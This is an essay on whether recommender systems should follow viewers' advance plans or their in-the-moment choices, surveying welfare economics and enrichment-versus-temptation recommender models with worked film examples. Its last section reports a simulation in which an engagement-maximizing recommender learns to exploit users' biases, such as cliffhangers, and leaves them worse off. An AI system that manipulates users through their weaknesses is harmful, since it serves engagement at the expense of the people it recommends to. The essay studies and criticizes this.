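| Documentaries | 18 plays from 150 displays (12%) | 2 from 50 (4%) | 20 from 200 (10%) |
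| Comedies | 18 plays from 150 displays (12%) | 27 from 300 (9%) | 45 from 450 (10%) |

On weeknights, users are now more than twice as likely to play a comedy when they see one, but the overall rates do not show this. What a service displays can also depend on a user's earlier choices. If a user keeps skipping documentaries, the service may show her fewer, and adjusting for what she was shown would then remove part of the effect researchers want to measure. The best solution is to randomize the order in which users see their saved titles. Netflix's experiment with categories suggests this is feasible on a large scale.

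Unlike rental records, streaming logs can compare what a user plays now with what she saves for later from the same screen, since services often offer both options for each title. If she tends to save the documentaries and play the comedies, a change of mood is a poor explanation, because her mood and the available titles are the same for both choices. She might still save documentaries because they are easy to forget or because saving them suits her self-image. To get a more serious advance choice, the service could sometimes ask users to pick one saved title for Saturday, then show them all their saved titles in random order that day.

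## Whether the earlier choice should count for more

Even if a streaming service knew that a subscriber ranks the documentary first on Monday but plays the action film on Saturday, it would still have to decide which film to put at the top of her screen. Read (2006), in *Which side are you on?*, treats such conflicts as a problem in the ethics of self-command. The economist Thomas Schelling had used the term "self-command" in a 1982 lecture, *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, for the steps people take in advance to restrict their own later choices.

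Kivetz and Simonson (2002), in *Self-Control for the Righteous*, retell Schelling's example of a drinker who takes Antabuse before a party, knowing that the drug will make him vomit if he drinks. A host deciding whether to offer him a drink has to favor either his earlier choice or his later desire. A recommender must likewise favor either what a subscriber chose earlier or what the subscriber wants now. Most people would favor the drinker's earlier choice, because drinking can ruin his life. Watching an action film is unlikely to do comparable harm, so favoring the subscriber's earlier choice needs a separate argument.

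### The case for Monday's choice

On Monday, neither film is about to start, so present bias reduces the benefits of both by the same proportion. The subscriber therefore ranks them by their total benefits, 8 against 6, as someone without present bias would. On Saturday, present bias reduces only the documentary's later benefit.

Anyone who thinks later benefits should count in full will therefore prefer Monday's choice. Economists call this standard long-run utility, the total value of an option with β set to 1. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) describes it as one of two common standards for these conflicts. The other is the Pareto criterion, under which one option is better only if it is better from the standpoint of every period. It can't rank the two films, because the one that is better from Monday's standpoint is worse from Saturday's.

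The philosopher David Brink, quoted in LSE's *Should We Delay Gratification?*, argues that later benefits should count in full because the person who makes a sacrifice now is compensated later. The subscriber gives up 3 points of fun on Saturday and receives 5 points afterwards. This argument is weaker if the person who benefits is only loosely connected to the person who made the sacrifice, as might be true over several decades. That seems unlikely to be a problem for a film whose benefits arrive within a few weeks.

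A bigger problem is that she may never get the 5 points. She might forget the documentary by Tuesday, or learn nothing new from it. The argument for Monday depends on this benefit, which queues and viewing logs don't record.

### The case for Saturday's choice

By Saturday evening, the subscriber knows how tired she is, what mood she is in and who is watching with her. If she is so tired that the documentary would give her no pleasure while she watches, its total falls from 8 to 5. The action film, at 6, is then the better choice even if she has no present bias. Monday's ranking can't reflect this unless she predicted how tired she would be.

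A viewer who picks a documentary on Monday for a later evening doesn't have to sit through it that day, and the effort can seem smaller when it is further off. Kivetz and Simonson asked 180 travellers to choose between a European holiday worth $2,900 and $3,000 in cash as their prize if they won a hypothetical sweepstake. When the odds of winning were one in 50, 13% chose the holiday, compared with 36% when the odds were one in a million. The researchers' explanation is that giving up cash hurts less when the outcome seems less real. If so, saving a documentary for some unspecified evening may be just as painless, and a service may learn little from it about whether the viewer would give up an evening to watch it.

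However, the subscriber's choice on Saturday doesn't have complete authority just because she would sit through the dull evening then. If she skips the documentary, she loses its benefits the following week, when it is too late to change the choice.

Monday's choice also gains no authority just from coming first, since she may have had a different preference the Friday before.

### When people plan to indulge

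So far, the earlier choice has been the serious one, but people sometimes plan ahead to make sure they have fun. Kivetz and Simonson ran a real lottery in which female airport travellers chose their prize in advance, either $85 in cash or a spa treatment worth up to $80. When the draw was a week away, 18% chose the spa, compared with 36% when it was 14 weeks away, a difference of 18 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 3 to 34). In four tests with hypothetical prizes, the share choosing the luxury was also 5 to 11 points higher with a longer delay, but none of these differences was statistically significant.

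Choosing the spa treatment over $85 in cash looks wasteful, because the cash would pay for the treatment with money left over. The researchers think some people choose it because they expect to spend any cash on necessities. Another of their experiments supports this. In it, 25% of people chose a $70 massage or facial over $80 in cash, but only 9% chose $70 of grocery credit over the same amount of cash. When people chose directly between the spa treatment and the groceries, 63% preferred the groceries. People who find a massage hard to justify may want to commit themselves to it.

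People may also come to favour indulgence when they look back after a long time. In *Repenting Hyperopia*, Kivetz and Keinan (2006) use "hyperopia" to mean excessive farsightedness, and argue that regret over virtuous choices grows as guilt about indulgence fades. In one of their studies, students and alumni looked back on their college winter breaks, in some cases after 40 years. Those looking back after a longer time felt more regret about having indulged too little, and less about having worked, studied or saved too little.

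In *Remedying Hyperopia*, Keinan and Kivetz (2008) tested whether thinking about distant regret changes real choices. They offered 122 students a lottery in which the prize was their choice of a $30 drugstore voucher or a nightlife magazine subscription. Some students first predicted which choice they would regret more.

| What students considered before choosing | Chose the magazine |
|---|---|
| Regret in ten years | 68% |
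| Regret tomorrow | 34% |
| Regret at an unspecified time | 38% |
| No question about regret | 40% |

In another experiment, students recalled a time when they had chosen either work or pleasure, then picked between $5 and four chocolate truffles. Among those who recalled choosing work, 67% took the truffles if the decision was at least five years old, compared with 38% if it was from the previous week. But students reported little regret even about the older decisions. On a scale from 1 to 7, regret averaged 2.5 among those who had chosen work and 2.2 among those who had chosen pleasure. These groups had only about 20 people each, so the difference could easily be chance.

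This evidence shows that people can worry about indulging too little, but not that they watch too many documentaries. Few people will look back after 40 years and wish they had seen more action films, and a great documentary may well make for a more memorable evening. Aversion to indulgence also varies between people. Haws and Poynor (2008), in *Seize the Day!*, measured it as a trait and found it distinct from high self-control. Mehta and colleagues (2014), in *When Does a Higher Construal Level Increase or Decrease Indulgence?*, found that thinking more abstractly can raise or lower indulgence, depending partly on how much people focus on themselves.

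For a recommender, following advance choices is a different policy from promoting "should" films. A subscriber who thinks she works too hard may queue a comedy on Monday, then feel on Saturday that she ought to watch something useful. Following her earlier choice would then mean recommending the comedy.

### A criterion based only on choices

In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) propose a way to judge what is better for a person without first deciding what she truly wants. Option x is unambiguously chosen over option y, written x P* y, if she never chooses y when x is available in any choice situation that counts.

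A choice situation consists of a set of options and what the two economists call an ancillary condition, such as the time of choice. An ancillary condition is a feature of the setting that may affect a person's choice but that an outside planner doesn't treat as making the options themselves better or worse.

The subscriber picks the documentary over the action film when she fills her queue on Monday, but picks the action film over the documentary on Saturday night. Neither film is unambiguously chosen over the other, because she has picked each one when the other was available. If the catalogue also contains a sequel that she never picks when either film is available, both films are unambiguously chosen over the sequel. The criterion can therefore rule out much of a catalogue, but it doesn't rank the documentary against the action film.

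Bernheim and Rangel prove that no criterion can make finer distinctions than theirs without sometimes overruling a choice that counts. A service that says the documentary is better for her must therefore overrule Saturday's choice or give a reason not to count it.

Moods need separate treatment, because the two economists regard a state such as hunger as relevant to a person's welfare. They would describe an option by what the person consumes in each state. If tiredness works the same way, "a documentary when I'm rested" and "a documentary when I'm exhausted" are different options, and she can consistently want the documentary on rested evenings and the action film on exhausted ones. If moods fully explain the reversal, the recommender only has to learn whether she is rested or exhausted that evening, and doesn't have to choose between her Monday and Saturday choices.

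The service could ask her which choice should count, but Bernheim and Rangel point out that she would have to answer before the moment of choice, when the film is still at a distance. Her answer would be another advance choice, so it can't establish that advance choices are the better guide. Asking whether that answer should count would raise the same problem. The service could instead wait until Sunday and ask what she regrets, but the experiments on regret suggest her answer might be different in ten years.

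### Reasons to leave a choice out

Bernheim and Rangel would exclude a choice if the person misunderstood what she was choosing between, for example because she overlooked an option, forgot a relevant fact or wrongly predicted the consequences. Their example is American visitors to Britain who look left, step into the road and get hit by a car coming from the right. The visitors wanted to cross safely, so their decision to step out doesn't show what they preferred.

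Similar reasons can count against either film choice. Saturday's choice shouldn't count for much if the action film started automatically before the subscriber saw that the documentary was available. The same is true of Monday's choice if she thought the four-hour documentary lasted 50 minutes. Projection bias could also be a reason to discount Monday's choice if there is evidence that she misjudged how she would feel.

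If a subscriber plans to watch a documentary but later chooses an action film, her change of mind doesn't settle which choice should count for more. Neither does the fact that the action film was more fun or that a documentary is more respectable. Present bias alone doesn't settle it either, because a subscriber with a β of 0.5 can know exactly what both films offer and still choose the action film without making a factual mistake.

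Bernheim and Rangel do exclude some tempting choices for addiction. They use evidence from neuroscience to argue that repeated drug use damages the way the brain predicts rewards when drug-related cues are present. Extending this to films would require evidence that a thriller's poster causes a comparable error, and frequent clicks on the poster don't show that. *Neural Evidence and Behavioural Welfare Economics* (2025) sets out a model in which cues temporarily reduce the influence of long-run considerations. An analyst may then treat choices dominated by short-run utility as mistakes, but must decide which utility should be the standard as well as describe how people choose.

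Bernheim and Rangel consider another rule for excluding choices, which would ignore decisions that people make in stages and keep only those they settle all at once, but it doesn't favour Monday's choice between the two films. When someone spreads a budget over many periods, the remaining choices do support the plan she prefers at the start, because nobody can choose past consumption and so later choices show too little about how she would compare whole plans. That result requires options that trade off smoothly between periods, whereas the film viewer chooses between the same two films for the same evening on both days.

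### Whether there is a true preference to find

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object to the idea that someone like the subscriber has a true preference hidden by her mistakes. Preference purification means working out what a person would have chosen if psychological influences hadn't distorted her reasoning, and treating that as what is good for her. They argue that this approach assumes a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell, and that its supporters never explain the psychology of this inner agent.

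Infante and colleagues use the snack experiment by Read and van Leeuwen as an example. The time of day when someone orders a snack seems a poor reason to want a different snack a week later, so the choices look inconsistent. But the inconsistency doesn't show whether the apple or the Mars bar is the right choice. They accept that some cases are easier. If two energy suppliers sell exactly the same product, a customer who picks the more expensive tariff has probably made a mistake, because price provides an objective ranking that is missing when someone chooses between two films.

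In *Nudge*, Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein describe bad decisions as ones people wouldn't make if they paid full attention and had complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. Full attention and information might not settle the subscriber's choice, since she may already know both films well and still be unsure how much an enjoyable evening matters compared with learning something. Complete self-control would settle it only if self-control means following Monday's plan. Self-control can also mean making oneself indulge, as it did for the travellers in Kivetz and Simonson's study who gave up cash to make sure they got a massage.

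The most promising reply comes from *The Econ within or the Econ above?* (Beck, 2023), which distinguishes procedural rationality (how a person reasons) from structural rationality (whether her attitudes fit together). Beck argues that structural rationality can explain the idea behind purification without an inner agent. On this view, one can ask which preference fits best with the subscriber's other desires and beliefs, without imagining a hidden planner who wants the documentary.

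This sometimes gives a clear answer. If she says she wants to learn about the war in Papua New Guinea, enjoyed the last three documentaries she played and complains on Sundays about wasted evenings, playing the documentary fits her attitudes better. But she could also make her attitudes consistent by deciding that she doesn't care much about the war. If both changes are equally reasonable, there may be no fact about which film she truly prefers until she decides. Beck's reply therefore supports the idea of purification more than it supports any particular recommendation.

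### What a recommender could do on Saturday

The table applies each position to the documentary she queued on Monday.

| Position | Judgement about the documentary | What the recommender may do |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run utility | Better than the action film, if its later benefits are real | Put it first and make the action film less prominent |
| Authority of the immediate choice | Worse for tonight if she passes it over | Rank films by what she is likely to choose now, and use the queue only as a reminder |
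| Bernheim and Rangel | Neither better nor worse than the action film | Offer both, and favour one only after finding a mistake in the other choice |
| Infante and colleagues | No hidden preference settles the matter | Offer both, without claiming that steering her serves her true preference |
| Beck | Better if it fits her other attitudes | Point out the conflict and follow her considered answer |

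Judging choices by long-run utility permits the most steering, though it depends on the benefit that is hardest to measure. Later recommender models try to estimate this kind of lasting benefit, but a better estimate wouldn't by itself justify overruling Saturday's choice.

All five positions would allow the service to show the two films side by side, with a note that she saved the documentary on Monday. She could then use Monday's judgement as well as what she knows on Saturday. This isn't completely neutral, because the two films take space from everything else. Thaler and Sunstein make the same point about a cafeteria, where customers tend to choose the most prominent food and the director has to put something at the front. The service has to put films in some order, but that doesn't mean the order should reflect its own view of good films.

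### Her list or a critic's

A recommender that promotes a documentary because a subscriber saved it is acting on her choice. One that promotes documentaries to everyone because experts think people should watch more of them is imposing the experts' ranking of what is worth watching. Both may show her the same film, but if another user has queued a comedy and never saved a documentary, the first will remind him of the comedy and the second will still promote a documentary.

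Should-minus-want scores describe why people might watch a film, not which film would be better for a particular viewer, so they can't justify the second policy. In *Exerting self-control ≠ sacrificing pleasure*, Vosgerau, Scopelliti and Eun Huh (2020) argue that choosing pleasure over usefulness is a failure of self-control only if the choice violates a person's own long-term goals and she expects to regret it. By that definition, someone whose goal was to relax on Saturday doesn't fail at self-control by watching an action film.

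Infante and colleagues compare the language of mistakes with open paternalism, using the example of a parent who limits a two-year-old's chocolate. The parent may be right about the child's diet, but the child isn't mistaken about wanting the chocolate. A service that promotes documentaries to adults who never asked for them is more like the parent than like a friend reminding them of their plans.

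The subscriber may have saved the documentary because a critic praised it. People often adopt other people's standards as their own, so the service can still treat the documentary as her choice while it stays on her list. Once she removes it, the critic's praise is no reason to keep showing it as something she meant to watch.

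## Recommender objectives that separate lasting value from immediate appeal

A service can judge what a subscriber wants from her ranking on Monday or from what she plays on Saturday, which are different evidence, and most recommenders rely on what she plays. They have an engagement objective, a goal their designers define by behaviour such as clicks, plays or watch time. A recommender could instead estimate how much lasting value each film gives her, separately from how strongly it appeals when she chooses. Researchers have worked out what such a recommender would show, but so far mainly for simulated users.

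### What a service can learn from plays

Suppose a service shows one film each evening to thousands of subscribers with identical tastes. When it shows an action film, 77% of them play it, compared with 50% for a historical thriller and 16% for a documentary. A service that maximizes engagement will therefore show the action film.

The percentages measure how each film compares with whatever else these people could have done that evening, but they don't show whether anyone was glad to have watched it. *Recommended Selves* (2026) describes this as a problem of second-order desires, which are desires about which desires to act on. A recommender that uses only behaviour can't distinguish viewing that a user endorses from viewing she would rather have avoided. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) adds that clicks and views over-represent fast, emotional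 reactions, so a recommender learns more about those reactions than about considered preferences.

The Netflix model that Zielnicki and colleagues built has the same limit. The researchers treat engagement and variety as good indicators of value to Netflix because both correlate with customers' satisfaction and whether they keep subscribing. But they decline to make precise claims about value to users.

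More viewing data won't solve the problem. In *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, Gorman and Armstrong (2022) explain that behaviour results from both a person's preferences and her irrationalities, the ways she fails to act on those preferences. So the two viewers in the earlier example could leave the same log even though they valued the documentary differently. To tell them apart, a designer has to add normative assumptions, Gorman and Armstrong's term for assumptions that link behaviour to values. For example, most people automatically assume that someone who is red in the face and shouting is angry, and that this is bad.

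### Enrichment, temptation and the outside option

Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, give each item two values for each user. Enrichment, u, is the value she gets from consuming it. Temptation, v, is its appeal at the moment of choice, apart from its enrichment. She picks the option with the highest choice score:

C = λu + (1 − λ)v

Here λ (lambda), between 0 and 1, is the weight she gives to enrichment when she chooses. If λ is 1, she always picks the most enriching option. If it is 0.25, temptation counts three times as much as enrichment.

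Anwar and colleagues use "enrichment" to mean whatever the user genuinely wants to maximize, without committing to a theory of it. A silly comedy can therefore be highly enriching for someone whose goal is to relax. This makes enrichment broader than the long-term benefit of a should film.

Present bias is a special case of the model in which u is a film's total benefit, v is the pleasure of watching it, and λ equals β. The choice score then equals the value tonight in the earlier example, which is 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 6 = 6 for the action film and 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 3 = 5.5 for the documentary.

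The model also includes an outside option, which is whatever the user could do instead of consuming a recommended item. For example, one of the three researchers ordered *Lawrence of Arabia*, a film of nearly four hours, as a first DVD from Netflix and returned it unwatched four months later. The researcher finally watched it on a 15-hour flight, where the film was no more tempting but the alternatives were worse.

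Anwar and colleagues want the recommender to maximize the total enrichment users get from the content they consume, on the service or elsewhere. A documentary that a user scrolls past adds nothing to this total, however enriching it would have been.

### Choosing among three films

The next example uses the formula that Anwar and colleagues derive for a single recommended film:

expected enrichment = P × u + (1 − P) × m

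P = Φ((C − μ) / σ)

P is the probability that the user plays the film, which she does when its choice score exceeds that of her outside option that evening. The outside option's score varies from evening to evening with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a value, and m is the average enrichment of her outside options.

Suppose λ is 0.25, μ is 4, σ is 2 and m is 2. The three films from the start of the section could then have these values:

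| Recommendation | u | v | C | Chance of a play | Expected enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary | 8 | 0 | 2 | 16% | 2.95 |
| Action film | 4 | 6 | 5.5 | 77% | 3.55 |
| Historical thriller | 7 | 3 | 4 | 50% | 4.50 |
| Nothing | – | – | – | – | 2.00 |

The user would gain the most from the documentary, but she watches it only one time in six. She usually plays the action film, but it adds only 2 points to what she would have had anyway. The thriller is the best compromise because it adds 5 points half the time.

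A recommender that considered only enrichment would show the documentary and do worse than one that maximized plays, because the action film at least keeps the user away from alternatives that are worth even less to her. Anwar and colleagues make the same point about a user who would otherwise gamble online. A cat video does him little good, but more than an informative lecture he won't watch.

The best recommendation changes when the user's alternatives are better. If outside enrichment averages 8, because the user would otherwise be studying or seeing friends, the action film gives an expected 4.91 and the thriller 7.50. The documentary gives 8, the same as recommending nothing, because it is worth as much as the average alternative. With these three films, the thriller is the best recommendation when outside enrichment averages less than about 6.5, and the documentary is best between there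 and 8. Above 8, recommending nothing is best.

A company that earns money from viewing has little reason to follow that last piece of advice. To follow it, a company would also need to know what its users do when they aren't watching.

### Why an extra recommendation can do harm

Suppose the service adds the action film beside the thriller. Like the cashews at Thaler's dinner party, the extra option can harm the user even though she is free to ignore it. In this model, she always takes the option with the highest choice score. The action film scores 5.5 and the thriller scores 4, so she never plays the thriller, and her expected enrichment drops from 4.50 to 3.55.

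The chance that she plays something rises from 50% to 77%. If the service tested the change on a random group of users and measured only plays, the extra film would seem a clear success. Adding the documentary instead would change nothing, because its choice score is below the thriller's.

Anwar and colleagues point out that the harm is unlimited in theory, since an item can be tempting enough to be chosen and also arbitrarily bad for the user. But their assumption that the highest-scoring item is always chosen exaggerates the effect. In a model with random variation in choices, like the one for Netflix, some users would still play the thriller, and the loss would be smaller.

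Because of the same problem, a service can worsen its users' choices by trying to learn what they like. Recommenders usually show a varied selection for this purpose, but a larger selection is more likely to include something that tempts users away from a better option.

### The greedy rule

Anwar and colleagues prove that a service planning for several evenings, rather than one, does best by recommending each evening the available item with the highest expected enrichment for that evening alone. It gains nothing by holding a good film back or showing a weaker one first. Computer scientists call such a rule greedy because it picks the best immediate result without planning ahead.

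In the example, the service shows the thriller every evening until the user watches it, then the action film until she watches that, and then the documentary.

The proof compares the greedy plan with one that starts with a weaker film. If the weaker plan would have reached the better film in time anyway, swapping the two changes only the order in which she sees them. If the plan would have run out of evenings first, the swap replaces a weaker chance of enrichment with a better one. The argument depends on several assumptions:

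- The service knows the enrichment and temptation of every item and outside option, the user's λ, and how likely each outside option is. It doesn't know which one she has this evening.
- The user always takes the option with the highest choice score, so a slate of several films has the same effect as the single film on it with the highest score.
- An item becomes unavailable once she has consumed it, and consuming it doesn't change the value of the others.
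- Her outside options don't depend on what happened in earlier rounds.

The third assumption is doubtful for films. A second documentary about the same war may teach a viewer less than the first, and an exhausting drama may leave her wanting a comedy the next day. If so, a service might do better by planning a sequence of films.

### Estimating enrichment from ratings and choices

No service can observe u or v, and choices alone can't separate them in this model because every choice depends only on C. With λ at 0.25, a film with u = 7 and v = 3 has the same choice score as one with u = 1 and v = 5, so users would treat the two identically whatever else was on the screen.

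*Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking* (2026) describes another model of choice, in which an analyst can recover a person's underlying preference from their choices alone if those choices were made from sets of two and sets of three options. This result depends on how the model's two systems combine to produce a choice, and it wouldn't help if people choose by a weighted sum of u and v.

Anwar and colleagues therefore add ratings. They assume that a rating reflects a feedback score, which combines enrichment and temptation like the choice score but gives enrichment more weight. People usually think harder when they rate a film than when they pick one. The model can explain a documentary's high ratings and few plays by assigning it high enrichment and low temptation.

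With hundreds of thousands of films and users, most pairs have no rating. The method fills the gaps by describing each user and each film with two short lists of numbers, one for enrichment and one for temptation. Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the products gives that user's u or v for that film. The first number for each film measures its appeal to everyone, and the others capture differences in taste.

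The computer starts with guesses for all these numbers and the weights, then repeatedly adjusts them to reduce two kinds of error. The first is the gap between predicted and actual ratings. The second occurs when an option the user passed over has a higher predicted choice score than the one she took.

The service usually can't tell what a user did instead of watching, so the researchers also assume that the choice scores of these outside options are normally distributed, that the service can learn the options' average enrichment from short surveys, and that an option's enrichment is unrelated to its choice score.

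That last assumption could easily be wrong. On evenings when the user turns down the thriller, her alternative must have had a high choice score. If that is usually because friends have invited her to dinner, those evenings are more enriching than her average evening off the service, and the formula understates the case for showing her a film, because she turns it down just when she has something better to do. If it is usually because she can't stop scrolling through social media, the formula overstates the case.

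The paper does not prove that ratings and choices are enough to determine the weights. It uses simulations to show that the estimates are good enough to use.

### What the simulations test

The main simulation compared the researchers' algorithm with four others, which ranked items by enrichment, temptation, predicted rating or choice score. It had 1,000 users, 250 items and 100 outside options. Most users had a λ near 0.25 when choosing and a weight on enrichment near 0.75 when rating. After 25 rounds of random recommendations, each algorithm ran for 50 rounds, and the researchers added up the enrichment users got on and off the service.

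The paper reports results in two settings. In the first, the items were less tempting than the outside options but better for users. Ranking by temptation or choice score did better than ranking by enrichment or ratings, because it kept users away from worse alternatives. In the second, the outside options were less tempting but better for users, and the standard recommenders did harm by drawing people away from them. The proposed algorithm did best in both settings.

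The proposed algorithm was bound to do best when the service had perfect information because, by the theorem, no other strategy can do better on average. It also did best in the more informative runs, where the service had to estimate everything from past ratings and choices, even when the researchers replaced the items' normally distributed values with skewed ones that included more extremes.

These runs show that the estimates can be useful when people behave as the model assumes. They don't test whether people behave that way, because the simulated users followed the same choice rule that the estimator assumes. Each algorithm also recommended a slate of 15 items a round, although the greedy rule selects only one and adding a second can do harm. The article doesn't explain how the proposed algorithm filled the other 14 places.

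### The MovieLens test

Anwar and colleagues also used data from MovieLens, a website where people rate films and get recommendations. The dataset contains 32 million ratings from about 201,000 users but no record of what the users saw on screen or chose to watch. The researchers had to construct the missing information for a sample of users and films:

| What the model needs | What the researchers used |
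|---|---|
| The films a user was offered | The list that a ratings-based recommender would have produced at that point |
| The film she chose | A film she rated, in the order of the rating times |
| Occasions when she took an outside option | Her ratings of films that weren't in the sample |
| The enrichment she got | Her rating, on the assumption that temptation doesn't affect ratings |

They fitted the model to this material, then treated the fitted values as true in a simulation. Over 50 simulated rounds, their algorithm gave users more enrichment than recommenders based on ratings or clicks.

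The theorem nearly guarantees this result too, because the algorithm had all the information about the world except which outside option would come up. The researchers say the result proves their approach works for "consumption of real items by real users". The films and ratings were real, but no user saw a recommendation from the algorithm or decided whether to follow it.

The constructed choices are doubtful as well. A rating time shows when someone rated a film, which may be years after they watched it. *Automatic Representation for Lifetime Value Recommender Systems* (2017) notes that the order of MovieLens ratings may reflect users' whims or the films the site asked them to rate. *Our Model Achieves Excellent Performance on MovieLens* (2023) warns that the way the site generates its data favors certain models, so good results there are weak evidence about other services. The alternative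 in this test was also always another film, so the test did not cover choices between a film and other activities, such as sleep or an evening with friends.

Treating ratings as a measure of enrichment alone can also bias the estimates. If people give an action film five stars because it was thrilling, the estimate of its enrichment will include some of its temptation. If they give *Schindler's List* five stars because they feel they ought to, the estimate will partly reflect their self-image.

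### Watchlist saves as a second score

A watchlist might offer another way to separate u from v, since people usually save a film when they aren't about to watch it. *Using Shortlists to Support Decision Making and Improve Recommender System Performance* (2015) studied shortlists, which are similar but hold candidates for one decision, while a watchlist can hold plans for many different evenings. With a shortlist available, people examined or shortlisted 5.71 items on average, compared with 3.04 examined items without one. Shortlists also recorded interest in items that people didn't choose.

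As an invented example, suppose a service could measure a save score, A, for each film. Saving gives enrichment three times the weight of temptation, and choosing does the opposite:

A = 0.75u + 0.25v

C = 0.25u + 0.75v

Subtracting C from three times A removes v and leaves 2u, so

u = (3A − C) / 2

The documentary has an A of 6 and a C of 2, so the formula gives (18 − 2) / 2 = 8, which is its true enrichment. The formula also gives the true enrichment of the other two films.

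It works only if the weights are right. Perhaps people save films partly because an exciting poster caught their eye, and the true weights in A are 0.5 and 0.5. If the service keeps using the same formula, it gets these results:

| Film | True u | Actual A | C | Estimated u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary | 8 | 4 | 2 | 5.00 |
| Action film | 4 | 5 | 5.5 | 4.75 |
| Historical thriller | 7 | 5 | 4 | 5.50 |

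The estimates wrongly rank the thriller above the documentary and shrink the documentary's lead over the action film from 4 points to a quarter of a point. These errors are enough to change the recommendation. With outside enrichment at 2, the service's estimates would be 4.13 for the action film and 3.75 for the thriller, so it would show the action film. The user would then get an average of 3.55 instead of 4.50.

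The saves and plays would not reveal the mistake. For example, a documentary might have an A of 6 and a C of 2, and the service might know the weights in C but not those in A. If saves depend entirely on enrichment, u is 6. If enrichment has a weight of 0.75 in A, u is 8, and if the weight is 0.5, u is 14. For each of these values of u, there is a value of v that fits both scores exactly. Statisticians call u unidentified because no amount of this kind of data could determine its correct value.

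A service would need other evidence about the weights. It could ask people a few weeks after watching a film how worthwhile it had been, but it would have to assume that their answers reflect enrichment. Real saves would be harder to interpret than those in the example, because people save some titles just to remember them, and what they save depends on what the service displays.

### When the question is how long people watch

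Anwar and colleagues study which item a user chooses, whereas *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models how long she stays once she has started. Length of stay matters more for short videos or social media than for a single film. In the model, the user has a forward-looking side that decides whether to visit the service and an impulsive side that can keep her there.

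In the simplest version, each item hooks the impulsive side with probability p, and the user then goes straight on to the next one. After each item there is also a probability q that her forward-looking side still gets something out of watching more. While she does, an item is worth v̄ on average, and staying for it costs her W, the value of whatever else she could be doing. If she visits at all, the expected length of her session and its expected value to her are:

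length = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)

value = (v̄ − W) / (1 − q) − pW / (1 − p)

The first term in each formula covers the part of the session she wants, and the second covers the part in which she is hooked and only losing time. The next table uses v̄ = 3 and W = 1.

| Content | q | p | Items per session | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Holds her interest longer | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
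| Harder to stop watching | 0.5 | 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| Harder still | 0.5 | 0.8 | 6 | 0 |

Two kinds of content each produce sessions of five items, but one is worth ten times as much to the user as the other. If p rises above 0.8, a visit has negative value and she stops coming. A service that kept increasing p would see engagement climb steadily and then collapse.

Kleinberg and colleagues argue that a moderate amount of tempting content can leave users better off when the content that hooks them is also more valuable to them. To find out whether this is true of its own content, a service could survey users about their sessions, check whether fewer people visit as sessions get longer, or insert suggested breaks. Users who leave as soon as they get a break were probably no longer enjoying themselves.

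The model also gives a different reason for caution about long lists of recommendations. If each option has a 20% chance of hooking the user, a list of five has a 67% chance of including at least one that does. In most of the researchers' numerical examples, the list that maximized engagement was at least as long as the list that was best for the user. They construct an exception, in which a larger selection makes the user more discerning, and she watches less but gets more out of it.

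In both models, the researchers favor the forward-looking self. Anwar and colleagues argue that this isn't really paternalistic, because a user who could pick a recommender at the outset would pick theirs. But that choice would also be made in advance, so the problem that Bernheim and Rangel raised applies to it too.

### Users who try to steer the recommender

*Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025) reports that some people now try to influence their recommendations themselves by deliberately changing what they click and watch. This makes the data even harder to interpret, since someone may play a documentary partly to get more documentaries recommended.

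Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, asks when this kind of steering is worth the effort. In one example, a person opens a music service to hear calm music while working. She also loves a singer whose songs distract her and keep her listening longer, so an algorithm that maximizes engagement favors those songs. She can train it to favor calm music by refusing to listen to the singer, but she gives up some immediate enjoyment each time.

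Suppose the calm music gives her a reward of 8 per recommendation and the singer gives her 6. When most other users prefer the singer, the algorithm will recommend the singer unless she refuses consistently. Refusing pays off only if she plans far enough ahead:

planning horizon > 8 / (8 − 6) = 4 steps

If she thinks fewer than four steps ahead, she accepts the singer and the algorithm has no reason to change. The closer the two rewards are, the further ahead she has to think. With rewards of 8 and 7, she has to think eight steps ahead.

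A button for signalling disinterest makes the algorithm easier to steer, even if pressing it is a slight nuisance. Suppose pressing it loses her 1 point and she listens to the singer twice as long as to calm music. The required horizon then falls from four steps to three, because she can tell the algorithm what she wants without having to give up the singer every time.

Shirali assumes that the user knows her own rewards and that the algorithm knows how each type of user behaves. In his model, the rational side decides whether to engage with an item, and the impulsive side controls only how long she stays. The subscriber who plays the action film on Saturday has trouble earlier, when she decides what to play. If temptation affects that decision too, steering will be harder for her than the formula suggests.

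### Using temptation against the user

To apply the enrichment model, a service has to estimate how tempting each film is to each user and how easily she gives in. Gorman and Armstrong warn that such knowledge is dangerous in a system with the wrong goal. They illustrate this with a simulated recommender that picks one video a day for a user from 1,000 candidates and tries to get her to watch it to the end. Each video has five features that relate to her preferences, such as genre and storyline, and five that exploit her irrationalities, such as cliffhangers.

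A version of the recommender that knew everything about its users got them to finish the video about 77% of the time. Another version always picked the video they would like best, and they finished it about 46% of the time. After counting what else users could have done, the first system left them worse off by an average of 2.4 points a day, while the second left them about 3 points better off.

Systems that started with less information also left users worse off, and they behaved more like the fully informed system as they learned. A system given only users' preferences did the least harm at first, but did more as it learned their biases. One given only users' biases at first exploited those biases as much as it could, then did less harm as it learned their preferences. Gorman and Armstrong conclude that it is safer for a system to learn people's preferences directly than to learn their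 biases and infer their preferences from behaviour.

The size of the harm in their model depends on the value they chose for what the user would do instead of watching. They assume that this alternative is fairly good, so a video benefits her only if it closely matches her preferences. With poorer alternatives, the same videos would have left her better off. If the alternatives were poor enough, the system that maximized viewing would even beat the one that picked her favourite, just as the action film beats the documentary in the three-film example.

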